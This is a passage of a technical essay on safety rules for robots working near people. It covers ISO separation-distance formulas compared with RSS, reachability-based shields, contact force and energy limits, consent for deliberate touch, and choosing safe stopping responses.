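The arm does not have to stop as soon as someone comes within 1.19 metres. ISO/TS 15066 allows the system to recalculate the distance as speeds change, and a slower arm needs less room. Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives a limit that falls as the person approaches:

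*v* = √(*V*² + (*aT*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*D* − *M*)) − *aT*ᵣ − *V*.

*V* is the person's speed, *a* the robot's deceleration, *D* the current gap, and *M* the sum of the allowances *C* and *Z*. In the example, the arm may approach at up to 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.19 metres away and up to 0.52 m/s at 0.8 metres, and it must be stationary at 0.46 metres.

In 2025, ISO moved the method into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. The standard (ISO, 2025) gives the method its own clause and a normative annex on the separation distance, which anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They noted that the instruction handbook for a robot cell must now also give the stopping distances and the number of people for this method.

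According to its introduction, the new ISO 10218-2 carries over most of the 2016 requirements. Some may differ, so an engineer designing a new cell should take the exact terms from the annex. The standard also cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. ISO (2024) has since issued an edition with a clause on speed and separation control, and Drives and Controls reports that this edition covers distances that change with a person's direction of approach. Because ISO 10218-2 cites the older edition by date, these additions do not automatically apply to robot cells.

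ISO 10218-2 covers workplaces where only working adults are present. It excludes medical and healthcare robots, service robots that the public can approach, and the movement of any mobile platform that carries an arm. A hospital could use the same calculation for an arm that works beside patients, but it could not cite the standard as evidence that 1.6 m/s is the right speed to assume for patients.

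### How the rule compares with RSS

| | RSS | Speed and separation monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | The robot may accelerate at its highest permitted rate | The simple formula uses the robot's current speed |
| Braking | A guaranteed minimum rate | The time and distance this robot needs to stop |
| The other party | A car ahead brakes at up to a set rate; a pedestrian speeds up, then stops | The person keeps approaching until the robot has stopped |
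| The other party's duties | To respond properly | None |
| Sensing errors | Handled outside the rule | Added to the distance |
| After the distance is lost | Brake at the guaranteed rate or harder until the gap is safe again | Slow down or stop until the gap is large enough again |

The rule for arms closely matches the passive safety condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved for ground robots. *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ is the robot's stopping distance, and *S*ₕ is the person's speed multiplied by the time the robot takes to stop.

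RSS requires more space even though it assumes that the person will stop. With the example pedestrian values from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.74 metres before stopping, compared with the 0.64 metres in the table. RSS has to include that whole distance because it is designed to bring both parties to rest without contact.

The difference in the first row can also affect safety. If the arm in the example can still accelerate at 3.3 m/s² during its reaction time, it will be moving at 1.33 m/s when it starts to brake. It then needs longer to stop, and the required distance rises from 1.19 to 1.48 metres. The full formula covers this case because it integrates the robot's actual speed over the reaction time. An engineer who uses the simple version must either prevent the arm from accelerating during that time or enter the arm's highest possible speed.

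A person can still run into a stationary arm, so *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (Liu and Tomizuka, 2018) recommends combining its collision-avoidance software with an arm that is mechanically safe to touch.

### Why an arm is harder than a car

RSS treats a car as one body with one speed. An arm usually has at least six joints, and its links move at different speeds in different directions. The gripper may be moving away from a person while the robot's elbow swings toward them.

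The system has to check every link of the arm against every body part, not only the closest pair. A worker's hip may be half a metre from the arm's fixed base while the worker's hand is a metre from a gripper approaching at 1 m/s. The base poses no danger to the hip, but the hand and gripper need to be at least 1.19 metres apart.

An arm also has no lane, so its responses to two threats can conflict. If it dodges a hand on its left, it may swing toward a head on its right. Stopping avoids this conflict, because a stationary arm satisfies the distance rule for every person and body part. If designers let the arm dodge, they have to consider all the people and links together.

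The braking rate is also less predictable. If a light arm carries a heavy load and its brakes apply a fixed torque, doubling either the reach or the load halves the load's deceleration. In the example, either change would raise the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds and the protective separation distance from 1.19 to 1.82 metres. Real arms have heavy links and several motors, so the relationship differs, but an engineer who measures stopping distance with a folded, empty arm will get a figure that is too low for an extended, loaded one.

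The figures can also drift after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, payload, wear and dirty sensors among the causes. In its worked case, the robot reacts 60 milliseconds later, its braking falls to 1.2 m/s², and the allowance for sensing error grows by 0.1 metres. The required distance rises by 0.956 metres to about 2.86 metres, with 0.70 metres of the increase coming from the weaker braking. At a measured gap of 2.0 metres, the robot would have had about 10 centimetres to spare before these changes, but is about 86 centimetres too close after them.

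A rule for a humanoid's arms is harder to write because the robot has to stay upright while it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that the stopping time depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride. The paper therefore calculates the separation distance from the longest stopping time measured in tests, and does not present the result as certified.

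The person is harder to model as well. At the ISO arm speed of 2.0 m/s, the distance in the example rises to 1.35 metres, and the fastest arm movements recorded in Munich were well above that speed. The robot may also lose sight of the hand. Frese and colleagues describe a person whose arm comes between the robot and two of its sensors, hiding other parts of the person close to the robot. Software that used only the measured points would overestimate the gap, so they treat hidden space as occupied unless another sensor shows that it is empty. Their software also counts any object the robot has picked up as part of the robot, since a long tool in the gripper can hit someone just as a link can.

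### Checking a planned motion with reachable sets

A single distance is an imprecise test for a machine shaped like an arm. A more precise method predicts where every part of the arm will be until it stops, then checks whether any part of the person could reach the same place at the same time.

Software usually represents each limb and link as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. A capsule contains every point within a set radius of a line segment, so the gap between two capsules is the distance between their segments minus both radii. *On-line collision avoidance for collaborative robot manipulators by adjusting off-line generated paths* (2019) uses five capsules for a person and three for a seven-joint arm, which makes 15 pairs to check.

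The person's capsules have to grow with time. Suppose a sphere of radius 0.1 metres encloses a hand, the system measures the hand's position to within 1 centimetre, and the hand can move at up to 2.0 m/s in any direction. After 0.4 seconds, the hand could be anywhere in a sphere of radius 0.91 metres. The robot's capsules grow much less because its planned motion is known, so they have to allow only for small errors in following it.

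The software divides the planned motion into short time intervals and checks the whole of each one. Checking only the end of each interval could miss a collision partway through, the same kind of gap that Crisafulli and colleagues identified in their reconstruction of the RSS proof. A 0.4-second plan has 40 intervals of 10 milliseconds, so the 15 pairs require 600 capsule checks. The computer has to finish them before the robot's next command is due, which is one reason to use shapes as simple as capsules.

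For a gripper heading straight toward a hand, this method requires about as much room as the distance formula with the same speeds and allowances. The method helps more when the gripper is moving away. Suppose a gripper of radius 0.1 metres is 0.8 metres from a hand, measured between their centers. The gripper withdraws at 1.0 m/s for 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, ending 1.05 metres from where the hand started. The hand could touch it only within 1.01 metres of that point, so the motion is safe, although a fixed stopping zone of 1.19 metres would have forbidden it.

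The robot must also be able to stop safely if its next plan turns out to be dangerous. The software therefore adds a fail-safe trajectory to each short piece of intended motion and checks them together:

1. The robot starts at rest.
2. At each control step, the planner proposes the next piece of motion, and the software adds a stop at the end of it.
3. The software computes where the person and the robot could be at each moment until that stop is complete.
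4. If no body part can meet a link, the robot carries out the new piece of motion and keeps the new stop in reserve.
5. If they could meet, or the check is not finished in time, the robot discards the proposal and carries out the stop that it verified in the previous step.

This argument is an induction, like the RSS proof. The reserve stop remains valid after the person moves, because the software checked it against every movement the person could make within the assumed limits. The planner may propose any motion, since the robot starts one only after the software has verified a way to end it.

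RSS reaches the same result with a formula that engineers derive once, in advance. Here the computer constructs a new stop many times a second, so it can account for the arm's posture, load and actual path. However, the guarantee depends on more equipment working correctly. The sensors must locate every body part within the stated error, and the arm must follow its planned stop closely. The person must also keep to the assumed speed.

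### SaRA and the work built on it

SaRA is a software tool that computes these sets for people and robots. SARA shield, a safety layer built on it, decides whether the robot may carry out each proposed motion. SARA stands for Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis.

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) describes an early version. It assumes that no joint of the person moves faster than 2 m/s and that a system such as motion capture can measure every joint within a known error. Planning the arm's path in three dimensions would have been too slow for the controller's update rate, so the shield plans intended motions within limits on the speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the arm's joints.

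The shield changes the robot's motion only when its check finds a possible collision. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots near people, includes the shield with speed and separation monitoring as the default mode. In this mode the robot stops before contact, which suits tasks such as reaching for a target or moving an object while someone works nearby. Handover tasks require the robot to come within the person's reach, so they use a second mode that slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) replaces that fixed speed with limits on contact energy.

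Thumm and colleagues later changed how the shield predicts the person's movement, replacing the speed-based sets with their learned spheres and leaving the rest of the procedure in place. The induction then gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Their calibration target allows one miss in 10,000 predictions, so a robot that made 100 predictions a second would misjudge a given joint once every 100 seconds on average. Most misses would be harmless, because a miss would matter only if the joint ended up exactly where the robot was going. But the original version guaranteed no misses as long as the person kept to the speed limit, so a designer who switches to the learned version has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

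In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), researchers used SARA's energy limits to check the motions of a robot they had deployed in manufacturing. They analyzed the robot's trajectories, which is a weaker safeguard than a shield that can reject a motion while the robot is running.

### What the distance costs in productivity

A robot that slows down whenever someone is near gets less done. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, measured this loss in simulation. An arm picked up and put down objects for 15,000 seconds while the software replayed a person's recorded movements. The baseline controller used the speed limit given above and always assumed the person was approaching at 1.6 m/s. With the researchers' settings, an arm moving at 1 m/s needs a gap of about 1.48 metres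 from the person, and it has to stand still when the gap is under 0.49 metres.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed as a share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limit, fixed path | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Predicts the person's motion, may leave its path freely | 994 | 62.91% | Not measured |
| Predicts the person's motion, slows down and leaves its path only slightly | 789 | 92.91% | 0.81 |

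The standard method slowed the robot by 85 percent from its planned speed. The lap counts suggest an even larger loss, but if laps rose in proportion to speed, the baseline would have completed about 146 laps, so something besides speed must have reduced its count. The average speed is probably the better measure of how much the rule slows the robot. Both figures apply when someone spends a lot of time close to the arm, and a robot whose operator visits once an hour would lose far less.

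Part of the improvement comes from letting the arm move around the person. The controller that could leave its path freely completed the most laps, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swung into the operator's workspace. The third controller kept its average path error to 1.4 centimetres, compared with 3.8. It still missed about 7 percent of its waypoints, which is a problem if the robot has to pick up a part at one of them.

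The rest of the improvement comes from predicting the person's motion. The baseline assumes the person will walk at full speed until the robot stops. Parma and colleagues instead measure the person's acceleration and assume this acceleration will stay constant for the fraction of a second the robot needs to stop. In the 1.19-metre example, a person slowing at 4 m/s² would cover 0.32 metres instead of 0.64, so the robot would need only 0.87 metres.

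However, this prediction can be wrong if the person changes their mind. In a test with a real arm, the separation was sometimes below the minimum while the arm was still moving toward the person, because the person's motion had changed faster than expected and the arm could not reverse immediately. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger allowance, which would lose some of the productivity gain. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" holds only if the person's acceleration stays close to the prediction. The baseline does not need this condition, which is part of the reason its productivity is poor.

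Their controller also handles missed deadlines differently from SARA shield. It has 2 milliseconds to compute each command, and it missed this deadline in 0.0004 percent of cycles, or about 30 times in a run of 15,000 seconds. When this happens, the robot repeats its previous command, whereas SARA shield would fall back on a stop that it had already verified.

A smaller change brought a smaller gain in an experiment by Scalera and colleagues, cited by Himmelsbach and colleagues. Protective zones around the robot and the person grew and shrank with their speeds, which shortened a shared sorting task by 10 percent. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) keeps the zones fixed while the robot works but bases them on camera records of where people stand. Software proposes new boundaries for a laser scanner and compares the old and new settings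 on cost, cycle time and use of space. The robot stops when someone enters the inner zone and gradually slows down when someone is in the outer one.

A detour around the person can save time without a prediction, provided that it also obeys the distance rule. The method in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) takes the speed limit into account when it looks for a new path. Simple avoidance can break the distance rule. In *On-line collision avoidance for collaborative robot manipulators by adjusting off-line generated paths*, an arm moving at about 0.26 m/s curved around a person's resting forearm and came within 5 centimetres of it. The allowances for intrusion and measurement error in the example alone add up to 30 centimetres, so the rule would have required that arm to stop much earlier.

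Many sensors cannot tell a person from an automated cart, so a robot may stop each time a cart delivers parts. Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest saving time by recognizing machines. A thermal camera can detect a person's body heat up to 4 metres away, so the robot could keep a shorter distance from anything that is not human. But clothing, helmets and masks hide much of a person's heat, so there is a risk that the system will mistake a worker for a cart and apply the shorter distance.

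A designer can also shorten the required distance by assuming that people move more slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people move at no more than 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values and a robot that brakes at a constant rate from 0.3 m/s, the required distance is about 0.35 metres, compared with 0.53 metres at the standard human speed of 1.6 m/s. The robot gains room to work only because the rule no longer allows for a person who reaches or steps forward at normal speed.

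## Writing the rule for a robot that touches people on purpose

RSS counts every contact as a failure, and speed and separation monitoring stops the robot arm before a person can reach it. Neither rule suits a robot that hands over a tool, guides an injured arm through an exercise or washes a patient. A rule for deliberate touch has to allow contact and limit the harm it can do.

Robot safety standards already contain a rule that limits harm, called power and force limiting. It lets a moving robot touch a person as long as the force and pressure on the body stay below certain limits. ISO wrote the rule for factories, where most contact is accidental and brief, so it only partly suits a robot that holds or washes someone.

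### Impact and clamping

In ISO/TS 15066, contact is transient if the body part can recoil, as when an arm knocks someone's elbow aside. It is quasi-static if the robot can clamp the body part against something else, as when an arm presses someone's hand against a table. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that a collision typically starts as a brief impact and then becomes a push, or a crush if the body part has nowhere to go. For contact shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the force and pressure limits, except on the skull, forehead and face.

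To convert a force limit into a speed limit, engineers use a model with two masses and a spring. One mass, *m*, is the robot's effective mass, which is how heavy it feels at the point of contact. The other, *M*, is the effective mass of the body part. The spring has stiffness *k* and represents the soft tissue between them. The derivation has four steps:

1. The robot and the body part approach each other at relative speed *v*.
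2. The spring keeps shortening until both masses move at the same speed. If the body part was at rest, conservation of momentum makes that speed *mv*/(*m* + *M*).
3. By then the masses have lost kinetic energy of ½*μv*², where *μ* = *mM*/(*m* + *M*) is the reduced mass.
4. The spring has stored this energy, which equals *F*²/(2*k*) when the force on the tissue is *F*.

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted relative speed for a force limit *F*:

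*v* = *F*/√(*μk*).

A robot may therefore move faster if it is light or if the tissue is soft. ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming the robot does not bounce off. Zanella and colleagues show this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any bounce begins.

### Permitted speeds for a chest and a hand

The current ISO 10218-2 lists its body limits in Annex M. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO kept the 2016 values, as do Zanella and colleagues. The annex is guidance, but the binding text refers to it and requires the company that installs the robot to measure the actual forces and pressures. The binding text also requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head.

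*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* gives energy limits from the final draft of the standard. A blunt impact may put up to 1.6 joules into the chest and 0.49 joules into the hand. Each energy limit *E* is *F*²/(2*k*) for the brief-contact limits, so the permitted speed is √(2*E*/*μ*).

Suppose the robot has an effective mass of 15 kg. ISO estimates this mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, so the robot could be an arm with 20 kg of moving parts carrying a 5 kg load. The hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, and 40 kg is a reasonable value for the chest, which moves with much of the trunk. The reduced masses are 0.58 kg for the hand and 10.9 kg for the chest.

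| Type of contact | Chest | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Brief impact, body part free to recoil | 0.54 m/s | 1.30 m/s |
| Lower limits for lasting contact, same model | 0.27 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| Lower limits for lasting contact, body part unable to move | 0.23 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

In a brief impact, the robot may hit a hand at more than twice the speed allowed for the chest, even though the hand's energy limit is lower, because the hand is light and moves out of the way. If the hand is flat on a table, it cannot move away, and the robot has to move more slowly than it would for the chest.

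The second row follows ISO/TS 15066, which lowers the force limit for clamping but leaves the masses in the model unchanged. Zanella and colleagues object that a trapped body part can't recoil, so its tissue may have to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy. The third row accounts for this by treating *M* as infinite. Under this model, a robot moving at the second row's 0.65 m/s would press a trapped hand with about five times the permitted force.

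The robot's effective mass also varies with its posture and the direction of impact. ISO's estimate often makes the robot slower than necessary, but in some postures the true mass is higher than the estimate, so the estimate lets the robot move too fast. For a light arm with an estimated mass of 5.5 kg, Zanella and colleagues calculated the mass in many postures and directions. On average, the arm could safely hit a chest at about 1.5 m/s and a face at 0.22 m/s. They put the limit at 0.10 m/s if it is unknown which body part the arm might hit or whether the arm might trap it.

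All these limits apply to relative speed, so a person can exceed them even when the robot isn't moving. Someone who swings a hand at 2.0 m/s, the ISO figure for arm speed, into a stationary 15 kg robot arm exceeds the 1.30 m/s limit. A robot maker can guarantee that the robot's own speed stays within the limit, but the person may still get hurt.

### Where the limits come from

Most of the force and pressure limits come from pain experiments at the University of Mainz. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded when pressure began to hurt. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German accident insurers' association, says they used a small, angular plunger. They applied the load slowly, and ISO/TS 15066 uses other experiments to scale up the results into limits for brief impacts.

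Pain usually starts before injury, so these limits leave some margin for people like the volunteers. They may leave less for a patient with fragile skin, and a patient with little feeling in a limb might not notice an injury. The volunteers included no children. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the values to change in later editions, but the 2025 edition kept them.

In *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues (2023) note that most impact experiments used the cadavers of older adults, which makes estimates of injury risk very uncertain. Zanella and colleagues add that there is little data on mild injuries in living people. A designer of a hospital robot therefore has pain limits from healthy adults and injury limits from the cadavers of older adults, neither of which fits a sick child well.

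### What the limits leave out

The energy limits above assume a blunt robot. For a sharp edge that traps a hand, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* uses a limit of 0.02 joules, taken from tests by Kirschner and colleagues. A 15 kg robot stays under this limit only below about 0.05 m/s. ISO's reduced-speed mode allows 0.25 m/s. At that speed, the same robot has 0.47 joules of kinetic energy, more than 20 times that limit.

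A tool can therefore make a safe arm dangerous. Contact area matters even without a sharp edge, because pressure is force divided by area. When pressure limits the speed, a pad with twice the area lets the robot move twice as fast. A robot that picks up a narrow tool needs a new speed limit, even if the tool is very light.

The limits also apply to whole regions of the body. The framework uses a single value of 0.11 joules for blunt contact with the face, but an eye is far more delicate than a cheek, so a robot that shaves or feeds someone needs a separate rule that keeps its tools away from the eyes.

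Repeated contact can cause harm even if no single touch does. A washing robot could stay below the force limit on every stroke and still rub the skin raw. An unpublished draft ISO report on contact with machinery includes a category for sliding contact, as well as categories for impacts and for sustained or trapping contact. The draft covers the body only up to the shoulders, and ISO had sent it back to committee by February 2026.

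Limits on skin contact do not protect the joints. Suppose a therapy robot pushes sideways on a patient's hand with 30 newtons, 0.6 metres from the shoulder. The push may feel gentle on the palm, but it produces a torque of 18 newton-metres at the shoulder, which may be too much soon after surgery. Hamad and colleagues treat the load on muscles and joints as a separate part of safety. They also cite work showing that jerky movements can endanger people with spinal cord injuries, and that unexpected robot motion can startle people into moving involuntarily.

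### Classifying a contact before it happens

Clamping may crush someone's hand, but a robot that treats every possible contact as clamping will be slow. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), by Thumm and colleagues in Munich, extends SARA shield to distinguish clamping from other contact. The shield still approves a motion only together with a fail-safe trajectory, but contact may now be acceptable.

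If the reachable sets show that a body part and a robot link could meet during a short interval of the planned motion, the software assumes the robot might clamp the body part unless it can rule this out. It looks for clamping against fixed objects, such as a table or wall, and between two links of the robot. Any of these findings rules it out:

- The body part can't reach both surfaces.
- The gap between the surfaces stays wider than the body part. The software uses body measurements that cover 95 percent of people.
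- Every point on the link is moving away from the other surface.
- The robot's construction makes it impossible for those two links to trap anyone.

The third test has to cover the whole link, because the nearest point may be moving away from a table while the far end swings down toward it. The researchers prove a lower bound on how fast every point moves away throughout the interval. When two hands overlap and the robot could trap both, the software adds their thicknesses and applies the lower of their energy limits.

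The shield then compares the robot's kinetic energy at the link with the limit for that body part, type of contact and robot shape. For a sharp edge against a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can recoil and 0.02 joules if it can't. The shield rejects the plan if the energy exceeds the limit at any point where contact is possible.

For blunt contact, the framework is stricter than the two-mass model because it compares all of the link's kinetic energy with the limit. A 15 kg robot could approach a free hand at only 0.26 m/s, compared with 1.30 m/s under the two-mass model. The framework allows a free hand to receive 2.0 joules from a wedge but only 0.49 joules from a blunt surface, apparently because the blunt limit is based on pain and the wedge limit on skin damage. The tests behind the limits for sharp contact used animal dewclaws as a substitute for human skin.

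Like the earlier shield, this one relies on bounded measurement errors and a limit on human speed, here 1.6 m/s. To classify contacts, it needs a map of every object that could trap someone. It also requires that the person's own movement not make the impact faster than the robot is moving, which excludes the swinging hand in the earlier example.

To measure the effect on productivity, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and tightening screws, in the workspace of a stationary robot. They then simulated how much of a pick-and-place motion the robot would have completed under different safety methods, compared with no safety method.

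| Method | Motion completed with a blunt tool |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop before any contact, as in the earlier shield | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% |
| New shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
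| New shield with contact classification | 92.6% |

Classification added about 10 percentage points with blunt tools and almost the same with sharp tools, from 82.3 to 92.5 percent. The gain with sharp tools makes sense because their limits for free and trapped contact differ widely, but the gain with blunt tools is harder to explain because the framework lists the same blunt limits for both.

With people working beside it, a real robot completed 93.7 percent of the motion using the new shield, compared with 55.9 percent using the version that stops before contact. This result matters more than the simulation result, because the people recorded for the simulation had no moving robot to react to.

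The researchers also tested the shield's guarantees on force and energy. They drove the robot into a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of trapped body parts, five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 impacts exceeded its force limit. To test free contact, they had the robot strike a pendulum with a mass of 1.1 to 6.1 kg. The pendulum's energy never exceeded the limit, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.7 joules.

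The pendulum test is weaker evidence because a pendulum shows only the energy the robot transferred to it. At higher speeds the readings were far below the limit, and the researchers suggest that the contact may not have been elastic. In that case, the collision may have absorbed some of the energy, so a low reading does not prove that the robot was slow enough.

The 2026 work described earlier, on learned motion bounds and on a manufacturing robot, builds on SARA. Thumm and colleagues planned to extend the framework to mobile manipulators and humanoids.

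The framework limits only the first half-second of contact. After that, in the clamping tests, a force sensor and a separate reaction program relieved the pressure within 100 milliseconds. Handing over, guiding and washing all last longer than half a second, and Zanella and colleagues conclude that current standards contain little about such sustained contact.

### An illustrative rule for sustained touch

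The following rule shows how the structure of RSS could apply to sustained touch. It is only an illustration and does not come from any standard or research group. Nobody has proved or tested it, and its numbers are examples. Before touching someone, the robot would need values for six items:

- **Region:** where on the body it may touch, and with which part of the robot or tool.
- **Force:** the highest total force and pressure.
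- **Speed:** how fast it may move while in contact.
- **Duration:** how long the contact may last before the robot must ask again.
- **Withdrawal signal:** a word, gesture or movement that ends the person's agreement at any time.
- **Proper response:** how the robot releases the person or yields to them.

The robot needs a margin below the force limit in place of the safe distance in RSS. It must begin to respond while the force is still low enough to stay under the limit until the response takes effect.

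Suppose the robot presses forward at speed *v*, responds after time *ρ* and then brakes at rate *b*, while the person leans toward it at up to speed *V*. Let *k* now be the combined stiffness of the arm and the tissue. The force can still rise by

*k*(*vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*) + *V*(*ρ* + *v*/*b*)).

The expression in brackets has the same form as the passive safety distance for a mobile robot. With *v* = 0.05 m/s, *ρ* = 0.1 seconds, *b* = 1 m/s² and *V* = 0.2 m/s, it comes to 36 millimetres. If the arm's motors let it give way like a soft spring with a stiffness of about 1 newton per millimetre, the force can rise by 36 newtons. To stay within a limit of 60 newtons, the robot must respond when the force reaches 24 newtons.

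A rigid arm pressing on tissue with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre would need a reserve of about 900 newtons, so no starting force is safe. The rule therefore requires a compliant arm.

Once the arm has stopped pressing forward, it should give way when the person pushes. Locking in place could trap or startle the person. In *Somatic Safety*, Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) describe dancers who held and moved robot arms during improvised performances. The arms locked suddenly whenever a dancer exceeded the manufacturer's limits on speed, force or position. One dancer wiggled an arm to find out when it would lock, but the dancers never learned to predict this reliably and had to move more slowly.

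### Testing the rule on a handover

Suppose the robot hands someone a 0.5 kg wrench. It may touch only the person's hand, with a force of at most 20 newtons, for at most five seconds. It offers the handle and keeps any sharp parts away from the person's fingers.

The withdrawal signal needs care because a person may pull on the wrench to take it, or pull an empty hand away because they have changed their mind. The robot can tell these apart by the load on its gripper. As the person takes the weight, the load falls from 4.9 newtons toward zero, and the robot can let go. If the hand leaves while the load is still 4.9 newtons, the robot keeps hold of the wrench and backs away.

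The proper response must be to yield first and release only when the person is carrying the weight. A rule to simply release when in doubt would fail here because a dropped wrench could hit a foot. From a height of one metre, it lands with 4.9 joules, ten times the blunt limit for a hand.

With that change, the rule works fairly well. If anything goes wrong before the person has a firm grip, the robot can retreat with the wrench and leave the hand free. As in the RSS proof, there is always a safe way to end the dangerous period, as long as the gripper measures the load correctly.

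### Testing the rule on helping someone stand

Standing up and sitting down are typical activities for which older adults need physical support, according to Hamad and colleagues. Suppose a robot helps a 70 kg person stand by carrying 30 percent of their weight, about 206 newtons, through a wide support behind the back and under the arms. The person says "stop" when their hips are 20 centimetres above the chair.

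If the robot let go and the person's legs gave way, they would hit the seat at about 2 m/s. If it held still, they would be stuck half-standing on tired legs. The best response is probably to lower them at 0.1 m/s, which takes two seconds. So here the robot must treat "stop" as "stop lifting me" and keep touching the person even after they no longer agree to stand.

The duration limit has the same problem, because the robot can't let go of the person if the limit expires halfway through the lift. It has to either start the lift early enough to finish in time or return the person to the chair when the limit expires.

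The force limit causes more serious trouble if the person's knees buckle. Holding them up would take a force equal to their full weight, 687 newtons. If the limit is 300 newtons, the robot can only slow the fall, and the person reaches the seat at about 1.5 m/s instead of 2. A higher limit would protect them better from the fall, but the extra force might bruise their ribs or injure a shoulder. The designer has to decide in advance which harm is worse, and the answer may differ between a person with brittle bones and one who has just had shoulder surgery.

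The handover rule can rely on the robot retreating, but in this task the robot can't safely retreat until the person is seated or standing steadily. Before each small part of the lift, the robot would have to check that it can still lower the person safely from the next position. This resembles the check for a fail-safe trajectory, except that the person must end up stable as well as the robot stationary. The designer would also need a bound on how a weak or frightened person might move during those two seconds, which the arm-speed experiments with healthy adults do not provide.

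### Consent and purpose

An engineer can test whether a robot stays within its limits, but someone else has to decide what those limits should allow. For example, only the patient can say whether it is acceptable for the robot to touch their shoulder, even though sensors can detect the contact. A test can show that the arm yields within a tenth of a second when the patient says "stop", but not whether the patient felt free to say it.

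The dancers studied by Benford and colleagues had good conditions for consent. They learned where they could safely touch the arms, and the team agreed on how to signal readiness and when a dance would begin and end. Two colleagues stood by with emergency stop buttons. The dancers were professionals who were used to physical risk and could step away.

Even so, an observer could not easily judge what the dancers had accepted. In one session, a dancer brushed their back against a moving robot arm while the person at the stop button looked on uncomfortably. Some of the dancers had disabilities, and the team tried not to overprotect them. A rule that set stricter limits for every disabled person could take away a choice they can make for themselves.

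Patients often have less control than these dancers. Someone being washed may be asleep, confused or too weak to pull away. If they can't speak, the robot can't treat silence as agreement, and a designer has to find a signal they can give, such as turning the head or squeezing a soft ball. If they can't signal at all, someone with the authority to act for them has to decide, and a carer may need to stay in the room to stop the robot.

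The purpose of a touch can also change without any change in force. A 20-newton grip on the wrist can steady a patient who is standing up or stop one who wants to leave. If a nurse sends a robot to wash a patient and then tells it to hold the patient still for an injection, every sensor reading may stay within its limits, but the patient has agreed only to the wash.

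## Choosing the response when stopping is not safe

The RSS proof relies on the car being able to stop and stay stopped. A car can do this because its brakes hold it without the engine, and waiting makes nothing worse. A robot's safe end state must likewise be one it can reach from whatever it is doing and remain in as long as necessary, even if one of its parts has failed.

For most wheeled robots and fixed arms, a standstill passes this test. A delivery robot rests on its wheels with or without power, and most industrial arms have spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails. Machinery engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, Category 1 stops the machine under power and then cuts the power, and Category 2 leaves the power on after the machine has stopped. For a delivery robot on a level floor, all three are normally safe.

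Stopping can endanger someone who depends on the robot, as in the example of the patient halfway out of a chair. It can also be dangerous because of what the robot is holding, how far its arm extends, or how it stays upright.

### Loads, tools and extended arms

Suppose an arm holds a 10 kg box between two pads that press on its sides. Friction has to support the box's weight, 98 newtons. If the arm is lowering the box and brakes at 3 m/s², friction also has to slow the box, which raises the total to 128 newtons. A hard stop can therefore make the box slip, and if the arm then holds still, it will drop the box. From 1.5 metres, the box lands with 147 joules, about 90 times the 1.6 joules allowed for a blunt impact to someone's chest. A better response is to grip harder and lower the box gently, since every 10 centimetres of lowering removes about 10 joules from a possible fall.

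Stopping can also be unsafe for a robot carrying a pan of hot oil. Braking at 3 m/s² tilts the surface of the oil by about 17 degrees, enough to raise it by almost 5 centimetres at the edge of a pan 30 centimetres wide. Even after a gentle stop, a hot pan or a knife can still injure a person nearby, so the robot should turn it away from them and put it down.

An extended arm can make a wheeled robot tip over when it brakes. For example, a robot might have a 90 kg base, with its center of mass 0.3 metres above the floor and 0.3 metres behind the front wheels, and an arm and load that together weigh 20 kg. If the center of mass of the arm and load is directly above the base's and 1 metre above the floor, the robot can brake at up to 6.9 m/s² before its back wheels lift. If the arm extends so that this point is 1.5 metres above the floor and 0.6 metres ahead of the front wheels, the limit falls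 to 2.6 m/s². The shortest stopping distance from 1.5 m/s without lifting the back wheels then grows from 0.16 to 0.44 metres. The guaranteed braking rate in the safety rule therefore has to depend on the arm's position.

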